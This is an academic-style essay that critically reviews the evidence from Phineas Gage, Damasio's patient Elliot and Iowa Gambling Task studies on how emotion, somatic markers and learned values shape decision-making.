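Damasio presents Elliot as a modern version of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. In September 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar over a metre long under Gage's left cheekbone and out through the top of his skull. He lived for another eleven and a half years. His doctor, John Harlow, wrote that Gage became fitful, profane and obstinate, and dropped his plans as soon as he had made them. Harlow also recorded that Gage wouldn't take $1,000 for a few pebbles from an old river bed, so he evidently still valued things, though oddly.

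The evidence for this change is very thin. Macmillan (2008), in *Phineas Gage*, points out that Harlow's main description of it runs to fewer than 200 words and appeared twenty years after the accident. There are only four primary sources. Later writers have nevertheless described Gage as a drunken, aggressive drifter. Even Dunn and colleagues, who are critical of Damasio's hypothesis, call him a conservative family man whose family relations broke down. Macmillan's summary of the sources contains no such breakdown, and describes Gage entertaining his nephews and nieces with invented adventures and returning to his family when he was ill. Richard Griggs checked 23 psychology textbooks and found distortions, omissions or errors in most of them, according to the British Psychological Society's *What the textbooks don’t tell you about Phineas Gage*.

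Gage also worked for 18 months at a livery stable and then drove stagecoaches in Chile for years. Macmillan thinks a driver on his route had to have the horses ready by four in the morning, deal politely with passengers, collect fares and drive for thirteen hours on poor roads. An impulsive and unreliable man could hardly have kept such a job. Macmillan suggests the routine may have helped Gage relearn his social skills, though he says this is speculation.

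It is also unclear which parts of Gage's brain the bar destroyed, because nobody examined the brain after his death. Hanna Damasio and her colleagues reconstructed the bar's path from measurements of the skull and placed the damage in both frontal lobes, including part of the vmPFC. Macmillan prefers a later reconstruction that places the damage in the left frontal lobe. Gage's case is therefore weak evidence for any theory of the vmPFC, and if he did recover, it is a poor example of permanent damage to judgement.

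### Damage in infancy

Elliot, Gage and the stockbroker had all learned how to behave before their brains were damaged. In 1999 Damasio's laboratory described two young adults whose brains were damaged before they could learn this. One, a woman, was run over by a vehicle when she was 15 months old. The other, a man, had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents and well-behaved siblings, and both had normal intelligence.

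The woman seemed to recover within days, but by age three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole, lied, attacked people and ran away from home. The man was a fairly quiet, unmotivated child, but after he left school he ran up debts, stole, and threatened or assaulted people. Each had a child and neglected it. Neither showed any guilt. Damasio's group had seen more than 25 patients injured as adults, and few of them had behaved like this.

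The two patients also did badly on the verbal tests that Elliot had passed. They thought of few solutions to social problems and paid little attention to consequences. In the moral interview they reasoned mainly about avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds do. Their bodily responses, by contrast, resembled those of patients injured as adults. They had normal skin conductance responses to loud noises, but in a gambling task they did not develop the responses that healthy people show before a risky choice.

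A natural explanation is that people need affect to acquire values but not to remember them. A child who feels bad when her mother scolds her, and good when a friend forgives her, gradually learns what matters to other people. An adult who has learned this can still state it after her emotions have faded. If so, valuing depends on affect more during childhood than the tests of Elliot suggest. The Iowa researchers thought that their patients might never have acquired the relevant knowledge, possibly because the damage had disrupted their responses to reward and punishment.

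However, both patients also failed a puzzle that involves planning a sequence of moves, and the woman made many errors on the card-sorting test that Elliot found easy. They may therefore have had a more general difficulty in learning from experience, including in tasks with little emotional content. The man's damage was on the right side only and extended to the outer surface of the frontal lobe, so it was not limited to the vmPFC. The woman gave avoiding punishment as a reason in her answers, although punishment had little effect on her behaviour. She may have learned less than Elliot had, but what she did learn guided her no better than his knowledge guided him.

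Two patients are very few to support a conclusion about how children acquire values. In the 1940s, Ackerly and Benton described a man with frontal damage from around birth. They cautioned, as Anderson and Tranel (2009) recall, that doctors would need more such cases before they could classify his condition. Like the two Iowa patients, he seemed little affected by reward and punishment. He stole at times but was generally docile and courteous, so early damage does not always produce the aggression seen in the Iowa patients.

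### What a single patient can show

A single patient is enough to show that two abilities are separable. Elliot could describe good solutions to social problems and predict how situations would turn out, but he managed his own affairs disastrously. Knowing the rules and the likely consequences is therefore not enough to make a person act sensibly.

The cause of Elliot's problems is much harder to establish. Eslinger and Damasio described a lesion confined to the underside and lower inner surface of his frontal lobes. In his book, Damasio says that the white matter inside the right frontal lobe was also destroyed, which left a large part of the right frontal cortex unable to function. Patients with damage to the upper inner or outer surfaces of the frontal lobes did not have Elliot's problems. This supports the view that the lower regions matter most, but his problems may still have required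 the additional damage on the right.

The evidence about feeling is also indirect. It comes from what relatives noticed, what Damasio sensed during long conversations, and how Elliot compared his emotions before and after the operation. That comparison depended on his memory of how strongly he used to feel, which could have been wrong even though he did well on memory tests.

Damasio writes that by 1994 he had studied twelve patients with damage like Elliot's, and that all twelve combined bad decisions with flat emotion. Twelve patients who reached him in similar ways can't show how often such damage leaves both emotion and judgement intact. People whose lives have gone wrong are more likely to reach a specialist than people who have the same damage and keep their jobs, and journals are more likely to publish striking cases. Elliot himself reached Damasio because he needed someone to explain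 his failures.

### Did Elliot lose his values?

Elliot most resembles Joseph in the interviews, where he gave ordinary answers about stealing and money that he did not follow in his own conduct. On this view, he kept his values but they no longer guided what he did. His remark that he still wouldn't know what to do suggests something different, because Joseph knows which option is best, whereas Elliot could list his options but apparently could not rank them.

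Damasio considers two explanations. One is that without emotion Elliot could not give his options different values, so none stood out. If so, he had lost part of his ability to value even in the thin sense. The other is that his thoughts shifted too quickly for him to complete a choice, in which case he might have had preferences that didn't last long enough to guide him. Neither explanation fits the day he spent reading a single document, because something about it held his interest and his attention did not drift. He was no longer motivated to sort the papers or, more broadly, to do his job at the firm.

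Elliot's valuing therefore seems to have been damaged unevenly. He still collected things, started businesses and married again, so he was not indifferent to everything. He could also be amused and briefly angry, so he is not a clear case of valuing without affect, and his case cannot refute the constitutive claim. But he had lost much of the emotional susceptibility that Scheffler requires for valuing in the fuller sense. If he still believed that his first marriage had been worth keeping, he met Scheffler's first condition, but his calm account of losing it makes it doubtful that he met the second.

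## The Iowa Gambling Task in patients with brain damage

Elliot gave sensible answers in interviews but made disastrous choices at home, so Damasio's laboratory at the University of Iowa wanted a test that would show the problem as it happened. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) described such a test, a card game now called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players see the result of each choice but never have enough information to calculate the best one.

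### The four decks

The player faces four decks that look the same and receives a loan of $2,000 in play money. The player tries to make as much profit as possible by turning over one card at a time from any deck. Every card wins money and some also carry a penalty, but the player learns the amounts only after turning the card. The game ends after 100 cards, which the player doesn't know in advance.

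Each card from deck A or B wins $100, and each card from deck C or D wins $50. The penalties more than cancel out this difference. Chiu and Lin (2007), in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, print the original schedule card by card. The first ten cards of each deck add up as follows:

| Deck | Total won | Penalties | Total lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $150, $300, $200, $250, $350 | $1,250 | −$250 |
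| B | $1,000 | $1,250 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $500 | $50 five times | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $500 | $250 | $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B therefore lose an average of $25 a card, and C and D gain $25. The schedule covers 40 cards per deck, so a player would lose the whole loan by using up both bad decks or double it by using up both good ones.

The order of the cards also matters. Deck B pays $800 over its first eight cards and has its first penalty, of $1,250, on the ninth. Over their first eight cards, D yields a net $400 and C $250. Deck A loses its appeal sooner. After four cards it is $250 up, slightly ahead of C and D, but a penalty on the fifth card reduces the gain to $50.

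Bechara and colleagues also asked some healthy people with excellent memories and high IQs to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, but even they could not work out the net gain or loss from each deck. Players have to rely on a rough impression of which decks are risky, much as people do when they choose a job or a business partner.

### How Elliot and similar patients played

In the 1994 experiment, Bechara and colleagues compared 44 healthy people with six patients who had vmPFC damage, and also reported Elliot's results. The healthy people tried every deck, went back to A and B for a while, and then gradually moved to C and D. Elliot also started by trying every deck, but he kept returning to A and B. The other patients played much the same way. Elliot played again a month later, the day after that, and six months later, and did no better. Five healthy people who repeated the game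 improved.

Nine people with brain damage elsewhere played as well as the healthy group, although several of them had poor memories. This makes it unlikely that the patients with vmPFC damage did badly because of brain damage in general or because they forgot the penalties. The laboratory later tested many more people. Dunn and colleagues count 45 patients with frontal damage and 35 with damage at the side or back of the brain, and report that only those with damage to regions that matter to Damasio's hypothesis did badly.

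However, the researchers had chosen the patients in the 1994 experiment partly because they were already known to make bad decisions. Their scores show that the game can detect this problem in people who have it. As with Damasio's twelve patients, they do not show how often vmPFC damage causes it.

### Skin conductance before a choice

For *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), the Iowa group measured the skin conductance of seven patients and 12 healthy people during the game. They left longer gaps between cards, usually more than 15 seconds, so that each response could fade before the next choice.

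Both groups responded after they won or lost money. As the game went on, the healthy players also began to respond before they turned a card, and more strongly when about to choose from deck A or B. The patients never developed these anticipatory responses. The Iowa group suggested that the earlier penalties had left the patients with no negative marker to steer them away from the bad decks.

The patients' responses to wins and losses show that their sweat glands worked and that the outcomes had some effect on them. But the patients lacked a response to outcomes that had not yet happened. The experiment can't show that this missing response caused their bad choices, since the lesion could have caused both separately.

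In 1999 the group compared five patients with amygdala damage, five with vmPFC damage and 13 healthy people. Both groups of patients chose badly, and neither developed anticipatory responses. The patients with amygdala damage also did not respond after winning or losing, whereas those with vmPFC damage did. In a second experiment, the researchers repeatedly showed people images with an unpleasantly loud sound. The patients with vmPFC damage began to respond to the images, but those with amygdala damage did not.

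These results fit Damasio's mechanism well. The amygdala would trigger an emotional response to a $1,250 penalty, and the vmPFC would bring back some of that emotion when the player next considers deck B. Damage to either region would leave the player without a marker. But the results also fit a theory in which the body plays no part. A person whose brain does not register a loss as bad cannot learn from it, whether or not his body reacts.

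### Three patients who knew which decks were bad

The most striking result comes from *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). The Iowa group interrupted ten healthy players and six patients with vmPFC damage at regular intervals to ask what they understood about the game. The researchers divided the answers into four periods, and the approximate starting points below are averages for healthy players:

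- **Pre-punishment:** the player has not yet had a penalty.
- **Pre-hunch (from about the 10th card):** the player has had penalties but has no idea how the decks differ.
- **Hunch (from about the 50th card):** the player suspects that some decks are better than others.
- **Conceptual (from about the 80th card):** the player is confident about which decks are good and which are bad.

The healthy players began to favour the good decks and show anticipatory responses during the pre-hunch period. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, later found that healthy players know more at this stage than the Iowa questions had revealed. That criticism, which concerns players who seemed to know too little, has less force against the result for the patients, because some of them chose badly despite knowing enough.

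Half of the patients reached the conceptual period and could tell the researchers which decks were bad, but they kept choosing from those decks and still showed no anticipatory responses. About 30% of the healthy players never reached the conceptual period but still played well. In this experiment, being able to explain the game was neither necessary nor sufficient for playing it well.

Half of six is only three patients, and they may not have had many chances to use what they knew. If they reached the conceptual period as late as healthy players did, they had about twenty cards left. Dunn and colleagues also report Maia and McClelland's suggestion that people who choose against what they partly know may be exploring to learn more about the decks. A patient might likewise go back to deck B to check whether it is still bad. This could reasonably explain a few choices, but it doesn't explain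 Elliot's results well, since he saw 400 cards over six months and did not improve. The use of play money doesn't explain much either, because healthy people play about as well with it as with real money.

The researchers asked the patients what they knew about the decks, but not what they felt as they reached for a card. The experiment therefore provides evidence about knowledge and bodily responses, but very little about conscious feeling.

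### Too much reward, too little punishment, or no foresight?

In 1994 Bechara and colleagues considered three reasons why the patients might prefer decks A and B. The patients might be so attracted to large wins that penalties could not deter them. They might be insensitive to penalties. Or they might be insensitive to the future in general, so that whatever was about to happen controlled their choices.

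After a heavy loss, the patients avoided the deck for a while, as healthy people did, but went back to it after a few more cards. Their initial avoidance already counted against the idea that they were simply insensitive to penalties.

The group tested the explanations further with two new versions of the game, published in 2000. In one, the player paid money on every card and sometimes received a reward. According to Chiu and Lin, the group made this version by swapping the plus and minus signs in the schedule. Over ten cards, the old deck B would cost $1,000 and return $1,250, which makes it a good deck. The good decks now had larger immediate costs and even larger delayed rewards. If the patients had simply loved large rewards or ignored punishments, they should have chosen these decks, but they did badly again. In the other version, the group made the long-term results of the bad decks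 even worse, but the patients' choices still did not return to normal.

The Iowa group concluded that the patients had "myopia for the future". The new versions are good evidence against the first two explanations, but they don't rule out that the patients had trouble giving up an early impression. They swap gains and losses but keep the order of the cards, so a deck that first looked good and then turned out to be bad now first looks bad and then turns out to be good. Patients who couldn't revise their early impressions would fail both versions, even if they cared about the future as much as anyone else.

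### Learning that a good deck has become bad

Psychologists call this ability reversal learning. A person learns that one option pays and another doesn't, then the experimenter swaps them and the person has to switch their choice. Fellows and Farah, in *Ventromedial frontal cortex mediates affective shifting in humans* (2003), gave a simple reversal task to patients with vmPFC damage, patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper outer part of the frontal lobes) and healthy people. Neither kind of damage affected how people learned the first rule, but the patients with vmPFC damage, unlike the other two groups, had trouble when the rule changed.

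Fellows and Farah (2005) then applied this idea to the gambling task in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*. Patients with vmPFC damage did badly on the original game but performed normally when the researchers rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Fellows and Farah concluded that difficulty with reversal learning largely explained these patients' poor scores on the original game.

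*Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function* (Fellows, 2007) describes animal experiments that fit this finding. Rats and monkeys with orbitofrontal damage keep choosing an option after it stops bringing rewards, or after the experimenter swaps its outcomes with those of a punished option.

The patients' results in the rearranged game are a serious problem for the idea that they cannot consider the future. Each card from A or B still won twice as much as a card from C or D, and the decks still differed in what they paid over time. Patients whose choices depended only on the next win should have kept preferring A and B. The results are also a problem for the claim that people need markers to handle uncertainty of this kind, because the patients learned which decks to avoid even though they still could not calculate what each deck was worth.

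Early penalties in the rearranged game may explain why the patients avoided the bad decks for the first few cards. A defender of markers could argue that a player who loses money straight away needs no warning from past experience. But early penalties don't explain why the patients kept avoiding those decks afterwards, since in the original game they soon went back to them after a loss.

### The Iowa group's reply

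Maia and McClelland had also argued that a difficulty with reversal could explain the patients' choices. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), answered that this was compatible with their hypothesis. They accepted that some patients with vmPFC damage have trouble with reversal, especially those whose damage is towards the back of the orbitofrontal cortex. But they argued that a person needs a stop signal to give up an option that used to pay, and that this signal is emotional and therefore a somatic marker.

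This answer makes the hypothesis harder to test. Fear felt in the stomach could be a signal to stop, but so could a fall in the value that the orbitofrontal cortex assigns to deck B. The first counts as affect on the bodily reading, while the second may count as affect only on the functional reading. If both are somatic markers, Fellows and Farah's finding can't be evidence against the hypothesis, but it can't support its bodily part either.

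The group had better arguments against treating reversal as the whole explanation. Like Elliot, many patients with vmPFC damage do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which shows that they can follow a change of rule. But no deck in that test has paid the player $800, and the patients might find it much harder to give up a reward than a rule.

Bechara and colleagues also pointed out that the patients leave a bad deck after a loss but return to it sooner and more often than healthy people do. Stout's mathematical analysis of the patients' choices suggested that they followed the most recent result and gave too little weight to earlier ones. This suggests that the effect of a loss on the patients soon wears off, which is different from stubbornly sticking to an old choice.

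Their most important argument concerned the patients who had worked out the game. A theory about how people learn from rewards does not obviously explain why someone who can name the bad decks keeps choosing from them. The group added that if these patients felt torn between what they knew and what they wanted to do, they should have had stronger skin conductance responses, not weaker ones. This last point is weak because it assumes that the patients would respond normally to an inner conflict, but earlier experiments had shown weak responses to other complicated situations.

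### Other patients who do badly

A low score on the gambling task is not specific to vmPFC damage. Fellows and Farah also found low scores after dorsolateral damage, although difficulty with reversal did not seem to explain them. Manes, Sahakian and colleagues, in *Decision-making processes following damage to the prefrontal cortex* (2002), found low scores in patients with damage to the upper inner surface of the frontal lobes. In their experiments, only patients with large frontal lesions took unusual risks. Bechara and colleagues agreed that dorsolateral damage can impair performance, explaining that it weakens the working memory players need to keep track of recent results. This is plausible, but it means that we cannot tell from a low score alone what has gone wrong.

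Research on dementia shows the same difficulty more clearly. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (Tavakolan Haghighi, Bertasini and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of a disease that gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes. Its behavioural form often makes people impulsive, careless of others or unable to manage money. One team divided patients with this form by whether they scored normally on standard tests. Both groups did worse than healthy people in the later part of the gambling task, when experience should have helped them. One patient scored abnormally only on the gambling task, then declined markedly over the next 12 months.

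These cases resemble Elliot's, since a person can pass ordinary tests of intellect and memory and still fail the game. But another team found that patients with good general abilities played about as well as healthy people, and some gradually learned to prefer the good decks. The disease also damages the insula, the temporal lobes and other regions, so we can't tell from these patients which region matters.

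The same review describes a game in which players earn money each time they pump up a balloon but lose it if the balloon bursts. The patients stopped pumping earlier than healthy people and did not learn to earn more. They were too cautious, even though patients with the same disease often choose the risky decks in the Iowa Gambling Task. Bad choices in the gambling task therefore need not come from a general taste for risk. A failure to learn from results could explain the patients' behavior in both games.

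### Imagining a loss

The philosopher Philip Gerrans suggests that the gambling task detects a problem with "mental time travel", the ability to draw on past experiences and imagine future ones while deciding what to do. His account explains the patients' behaviour without assuming that the vmPFC attaches emotional values to options. A healthy player who considers deck B might remember handing over $1,250 and picture doing it again. On his account, a patient may know that deck B carries large penalties but be unable to rehearse the loss in this way.

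This would explain how someone can know a fact and fail to use it. Many people know they will be tired tomorrow if they stay up late, but they go to bed only when they picture the morning. It also fits Elliot's remark that he still wouldn't know what to do after listing his options. He did well on tests of social consequences, but this counts against Gerrans less than it first seems to, because a person can list what would follow from an action without imagining what it would be like.

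The rearranged game is harder for Gerrans to explain, because it is not clear why changing the order of the cards should have restored the patients' performance if they had lost the ability to rehearse future outcomes. He could answer that players need to imagine less when the bad decks are bad from the start. But he would then have to accept that imagination matters mainly when a person has to overcome an earlier attraction to the bad decks, which brings his proposal close to Fellows and Farah's.

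Imagining the future may help people choose, but apparently only if what they imagine affects them in some way. If a patient pictured the $1,250 penalty in detail but it struck him as neither good nor bad, it is hard to see why it would stop him from risking it. So even if Gerrans is right about what the patients have lost, using that ability may still require affect, on the functional reading.

### Why knowledge did not guide the patients' choices

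Fellows and Farah have the best explanation of why patients with vmPFC damage score badly. It accounts for the patients' scores in the original game, their success when the cards are in a different order, and probably their failure in the version with the signs reversed. But because the experiments measured choices, they do not establish what was wrong with the three patients who could identify the bad decks.

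A difficulty with reversal can explain these patients too if people learn about the decks in two ways. They form beliefs they can put into words, and their brains also learn a value for each deck, which makes them more or less inclined to choose it. A patient might correct the belief while the learned value stays too high, so he says deck B is bad but is still attracted to it. This would fit Rolls's theory, in which the orbitofrontal cortex learns and updates such values. It would also explain the missing anticipatory responses, since a brain that has not lowered the value of deck B would not prepare the body for a loss.

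Damasio would say instead that no somatic marker supports the patient's belief. Both he and Rolls would expect the skin responses to be missing, so these experiments cannot show which of them is right.

Most of these patients also had damage outside the vmPFC. Later research on people with smaller lesions suggests that the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex helps people learn which choice led to which result, while the inner part, together with the vmPFC, helps them compare options by value. A patient who has lost both might know which decks are bad but have two separate reasons for choosing badly, and researchers could not tell from his score which one was responsible.

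A failure to update learned values explains the most with the fewest assumptions of the accounts considered here. It doesn't assume that bodily signals play a role or that the patients are insensitive to future consequences. The evidence that people need such values in addition to their beliefs is suggestive, but it comes largely from three patients. This evidence supports the functional reading of the dependence claim more than the bodily one.

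These patients also resemble Joseph. The ranking they gave the researchers did not guide their choices, so it was not what they valued in the thin sense of valuing. A different ranking guided their choices, and it put deck B too high. On this view, the patients were still acting on values, but they could no longer update them.

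## The Iowa Gambling Task in healthy people

Somatic markers should be easiest to find in healthy players, who are supposed to have what patients with vmPFC damage lack. In 1997 the Iowa group reported that healthy players began to favour the good decks, and to sweat slightly before choosing a bad one, before they could say how the decks differed. Bodily signals seemed to be guiding their choices. But this explanation works only if the signals arrive before the players know which decks are good, and track how good a deck is rather than some other feature of it.

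### What players know, and when

The Iowa group stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, and asked players to say all they knew and felt about it. Maia and McClelland thought such broad questions would miss a lot. A player might not mention a suspicion he was unsure of, or might not care enough to answer at length. In their 2004 experiment, 20 students answered the Iowa questions and another 20 answered much more detailed ones at the same points in the game. Students in the second group rated each deck and named the one they would choose if they had to stick with one deck for the rest of the game. They also estimated each deck's average result, how much a card won, how many cards in ten carried a loss, and how large the average loss was.

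The last three answers give the result that a player should expect from each card:

expected result = win − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss.

A player who understood deck B perfectly would calculate an average return of 100 − (1 ÷ 10) × 1,250 = −25, a loss of $25 a card.

Maia and McClelland counted a player as knowing enough, even without this accuracy, if the deck that came out best in his answers was one of the two that had paid him best so far. This is fairer than asking whether he preferred C and D, because A and B are ahead early in the game.

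At every stop, most of the students showed this knowledge on every measure, and they tended to show it more often than they acted on it. Nearly everyone who was choosing well could pick out one of the best decks, and most could give estimates that justified the choice. Among the few exceptions, one student chose more or less at random for most of the game, and another gave estimates that didn't support her choices, although what she wrote about the decks did.

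Maia and McClelland also point out that the 1997 evidence for good choices before any conscious knowledge did not reach statistical significance. But they do not claim to have ruled out unconscious guidance, since a player may work out an estimate only because someone asks for it and choose cards in some other way. They suggest giving players a second task that occupies working memory. If unconscious signals guide the choices, the extra task should do little harm to them.

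The game also makes conscious reasoning unusually easy, as they acknowledge. Players can take as long as they like, they see every result as a number, and the decks are fairly regular. Nina has none of these advantages when she chooses a flatmate. Even if conscious knowledge explains how healthy people play the game, markers could matter more in decisions like hers.

### Can knowledge and markers work together?

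Bechara and colleagues answered in 2005 that their hypothesis does not require players to be ignorant. Being conscious of a marker is different from being conscious of the facts about the decks, and a player might be conscious of both. They held that a marker helps knowledge affect what a person does, whether or not the person notices the marker. They even thought the new results supported their hypothesis. Maia and McClelland's students had known which decks were best more reliably than they had chosen them, so knowledge alone was evidently not enough to make them choose well.

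This is a fair statement of the hypothesis, because Damasio never said that markers replace reasoning. But it leaves out what made the 1997 experiment so striking. If players already know that deck B is risky, that knowledge could be making them sweat. A person who remembers losing $1,250 may well feel nervous when he reaches for the same deck, but his nervousness need not determine whether he takes the card.

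Maia and McClelland (2005) attributed the gap between what players know and what they choose to the need to explore the decks, so choosing from a deck that looks worse does not necessarily mean that a somatic marker was missing.

The two groups also disagreed about timing. The Iowa group argued that the anticipatory responses began too early for conscious knowledge to have caused them. Maia and McClelland reexamined their own data and found that by the 50th card, at least 80% of their students knew on every measure that C and D were the good decks. In the 1997 experiment, responses before the bad decks were not statistically significantly larger until about that point. This comparison removes the evidence that the body reacted before players knew which decks were good, although it is between different groups of players and Maia and McClelland did not measure skin conductance.

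The Iowa group's best remaining argument came from the patients who had worked out the game but had no anticipatory sweat responses, which they should have had if knowledge produces such responses. Maia and McClelland answer that the lesion may have cut both the route from knowledge to the sweat glands and the route from knowledge to choice. That would explain the patients' results without giving the sweat response any part in choosing, though nobody has shown that the lesions did this.

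### How closely bodily responses follow good choices

Later experiments measured skin conductance in many more healthy players. In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) reviewed 20 studies with 1,364 people and combined the results statistically where they could.

Fifteen studies provided data on whether players with stronger anticipatory responses chose better. Most subtracted a player's response before the good decks from the response before the bad ones, then correlated the difference with the player's score. The combined correlation was .22, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in bodily response were thus associated with about 5% of the variation in scores. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 57 in every 100 people with above-average responses would have above-average scores, compared with 50 by chance.

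Eight studies compared responses before good and bad decks. Responses were larger before the bad decks, but the correlation was only .10, so the kind of deck accounted for about 1% of the variation. The two largest effects, of .73 and .77, came from experiments with only 12 players each, and four of the other studies found no clear difference. The largest study, of 445 people, supplied about two thirds of the weight in the comparison and found a correlation of .09. Simonovic and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the comparison of decks, though not for the correlation of .22. Studies that found no difference between decks may therefore have gone unpublished. The true difference is probably small, but it may not be zero.

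Poor measurement could make a real relationship look weaker than it is. Sweat responses are slow, so the response to one card can overlap with the response to the next, and the studies measured them over different periods. But better measurement wouldn't show whether the sweat response or the knowledge came first. Good players may sweat before choosing a bad deck because they know it is bad, as Simonovic and colleagues accept. They also describe an experiment by Fernie and Tunney in which players learned to choose well after about 40 cards and could explain their choices, but their skin conductance didn't differ between the good and bad decks.

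In the Iowa group's own experiments, 20% to 37% of healthy people played as badly as patients with vmPFC damage, even though they showed anticipatory responses before the bad decks. *Does autonomic arousal distinguish good and bad decision-making?* (Jenkinson, Baker and colleagues) reports the Iowa group's explanation that these people enjoy risk and consciously override their markers. This is possible, but it lets the hypothesis fit both good and bad players.

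Jenkinson and colleagues compared good and poor players among 41 healthy people. Heart rate did not differ between the groups, and skin conductance did not differ reliably. Good players' skin conductance rose slightly more with the bad decks, but only when they played for pretend money. Poor players were no more impulsive than good ones on a questionnaire and two tests of self-control, so the experiment does not support the idea that poor players are reckless people who ignore their bodies.

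Sweating after a card may matter more than sweating before it. In a study of 40 people by Suzuki and colleagues, those who had weak sweating responses to the results of their early choices were more likely to keep choosing risky cards later. Anticipatory sweating was unrelated to how well people played. These findings fit the idea that affect helps people learn from wins and losses, but they don't support the idea that the body warns people just before they choose. Rolls could also accept the findings by treating the sweating as a side effect.

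The balloon game that researchers gave to patients with frontotemporal dementia has produced a similar result. *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test* (Jarrett, 2017) describes three studies in which Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow measured players' skin conductance during versions of this game. Players sweated more after a loss, when a balloon burst, but their skin conductance at any moment was not associated with whether they then pumped again or stopped. Most of the evidence for markers comes from the card game, and these studies are among the few attempts to find them outside it.

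### What the responses track

In the original game, the bad decks also have the larger wins and losses. A player who sweats before choosing deck A may be reacting to its poor prospects, or only to how much money is at stake. Tomb and colleagues (2002) separated these explanations by giving the good decks the larger wins and losses. Maia and McClelland report that players then sweated more before choosing the good decks, yet clearly preferred them, so the sweating can't have been a warning to stay away.

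The Iowa group replied that the responses might have reflected a negative marker in the original game and a positive one in the new version. This is consistent with Damasio's hypothesis, which had always allowed for positive markers. But skin conductance rises with either kind, so the body could guide the choice only if some other bodily signal distinguished attractive decks from threatening ones. Maia and McClelland noted in 2004 that the Iowa group had not found such a signal.

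Without such a signal, the response might make a player more careful, but something else would have to rank the decks. This would be close to the weaker hypothesis that Rolls attributes to Damasio.

Wright, Rakow and Russo (2017) tried to separate the possibilities another way, by asking people to lose money, which made A and B the right decks to choose. If anticipatory responses steer people away from choices that don't suit their goals, they should be larger before C and D, but if they reflect the amounts at stake, they should still be larger before A and B. Simonovic and colleagues include this experiment, which had 72 students, in both of their analyses. The correlation between responses and performance was .23, but the difference in responses between good and bad decks was close to zero, at .02. These figures give no sign of a response specific to the bad decks, but each is a single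 overall figure, so they don't show whether the responses changed with the goal.

The startle reflex does indicate whether a person's state is positive or negative. People blink at a sudden loud noise, and they blink harder if they are looking at something unpleasant. Miranda, Duschek and Mata (2025), in *The linkage between decision-making and bodily states*, used this reflex with 42 psychology students. After playing the Iowa Gambling Task, the students looked at pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures while hearing bursts of noise through headphones, and electrodes near the left eye measured their blinks.

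Better players blinked less strongly, whichever kind of picture they were looking at, with correlations between score and blink strength ranging from −.31 to −.39. Miranda and colleagues suggest that people in a good mood startle less and also rely more on intuition and bodily signals, which would help them in a complicated game.

But the researchers measured the blinks after the students had finished the game. A running total had been on the screen throughout, so the better players had just watched themselves do well, which could have put them in a good mood and weakened their blinks. The experiment also measured reactions to pictures, not to decks, so it can't show whether any student had a negative reaction to deck B before choosing from it. Testing the startle reflex as players considered each deck would be much more informative.

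### Sensing one's own heartbeat

Researchers can also test whether people who sense their bodies more accurately choose better. If players use their bodily feelings to choose, those who perceive them more accurately should do better when the feelings point towards the right decks, and worse when they are misleading.

A common way to measure this ability is to ask people to count their heartbeats silently, without taking their pulse, and to compare the count with a recording. But a person can score well without feeling any heartbeats. If he knows that his heart beats about 70 times a minute, he can estimate how much time has passed and give a number close to the truth. A link between good counting and good card choices might then come from careful estimation, which is useful in both tasks.

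Somatic markers may also influence choice without being felt, so even a perfect test of heartbeat perception would be better evidence about whether choice depends on consciously felt affect than about whether it depends on bodily signals.

### The attraction of deck B

The usual way of scoring the game adds decks A and B together, which hides a surprising fact about healthy players. Many of them like deck B. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, counted how often Maia and McClelland's students had chosen each deck. The averages over 100 cards were:

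| Deck | Students asked the Iowa questions | Students asked the detailed questions |
|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | 14.4 | 14.5 |
| B (bad) | 27.0 | 22.0 |
| C (good) | 30.7 | 31.0 |
| D (good) | 28.0 | 32.6 |

Both groups chose B far more often than A, although the two decks lose the same amount in the long run. Students who answered the Iowa questions showed no significant difference in how often they chose B and the good decks. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the detailed questions alerted the other students to the danger of deck B, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

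The preference is common. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) cites a review in which 13 of 17 studies found that people chose deck B as often as deck D.

Lin, Chiu and colleagues (2007), in *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, tested the preference directly with 48 healthy adults. Half played with two copies of deck A and two of deck C, and the other half with two copies of B and two of D. Everyone played 100 cards and then another 100 under the same rules.

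The players with A and C soon moved to C, and 20 of the 24 finished the first round with a profit. Those with B and D kept choosing the two kinds of deck about equally often, even though by the end they had lost $1,250 on a single card about eight times on average. Only three of these 24 players made a profit in the first round, and seven in the second.

Lin and colleagues explain this by how often each deck wins. Decks B and D both win on nine cards out of ten, so a player who stays after a win and moves after a loss will spend about equal time on each. Between decks A and C, the same habit leads the player to C, the right choice. The penalties in deck C only cancel the $50 win, so a player rarely ends a turn worse off, whereas half the cards in deck A lose money.

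A loss of $1,250 should leave the strongest marker in the game, so these results are hard for the Iowa group to explain. A defender could say that the frequent wins leave positive markers, which together outweigh the one large negative marker. But then markers would help keep healthy people at a losing deck, and would not be a reliable guide to long-term consequences. It would also be harder to attribute patients' choice of deck B to a lack of markers, since markers would be leading healthy people to the same deck.

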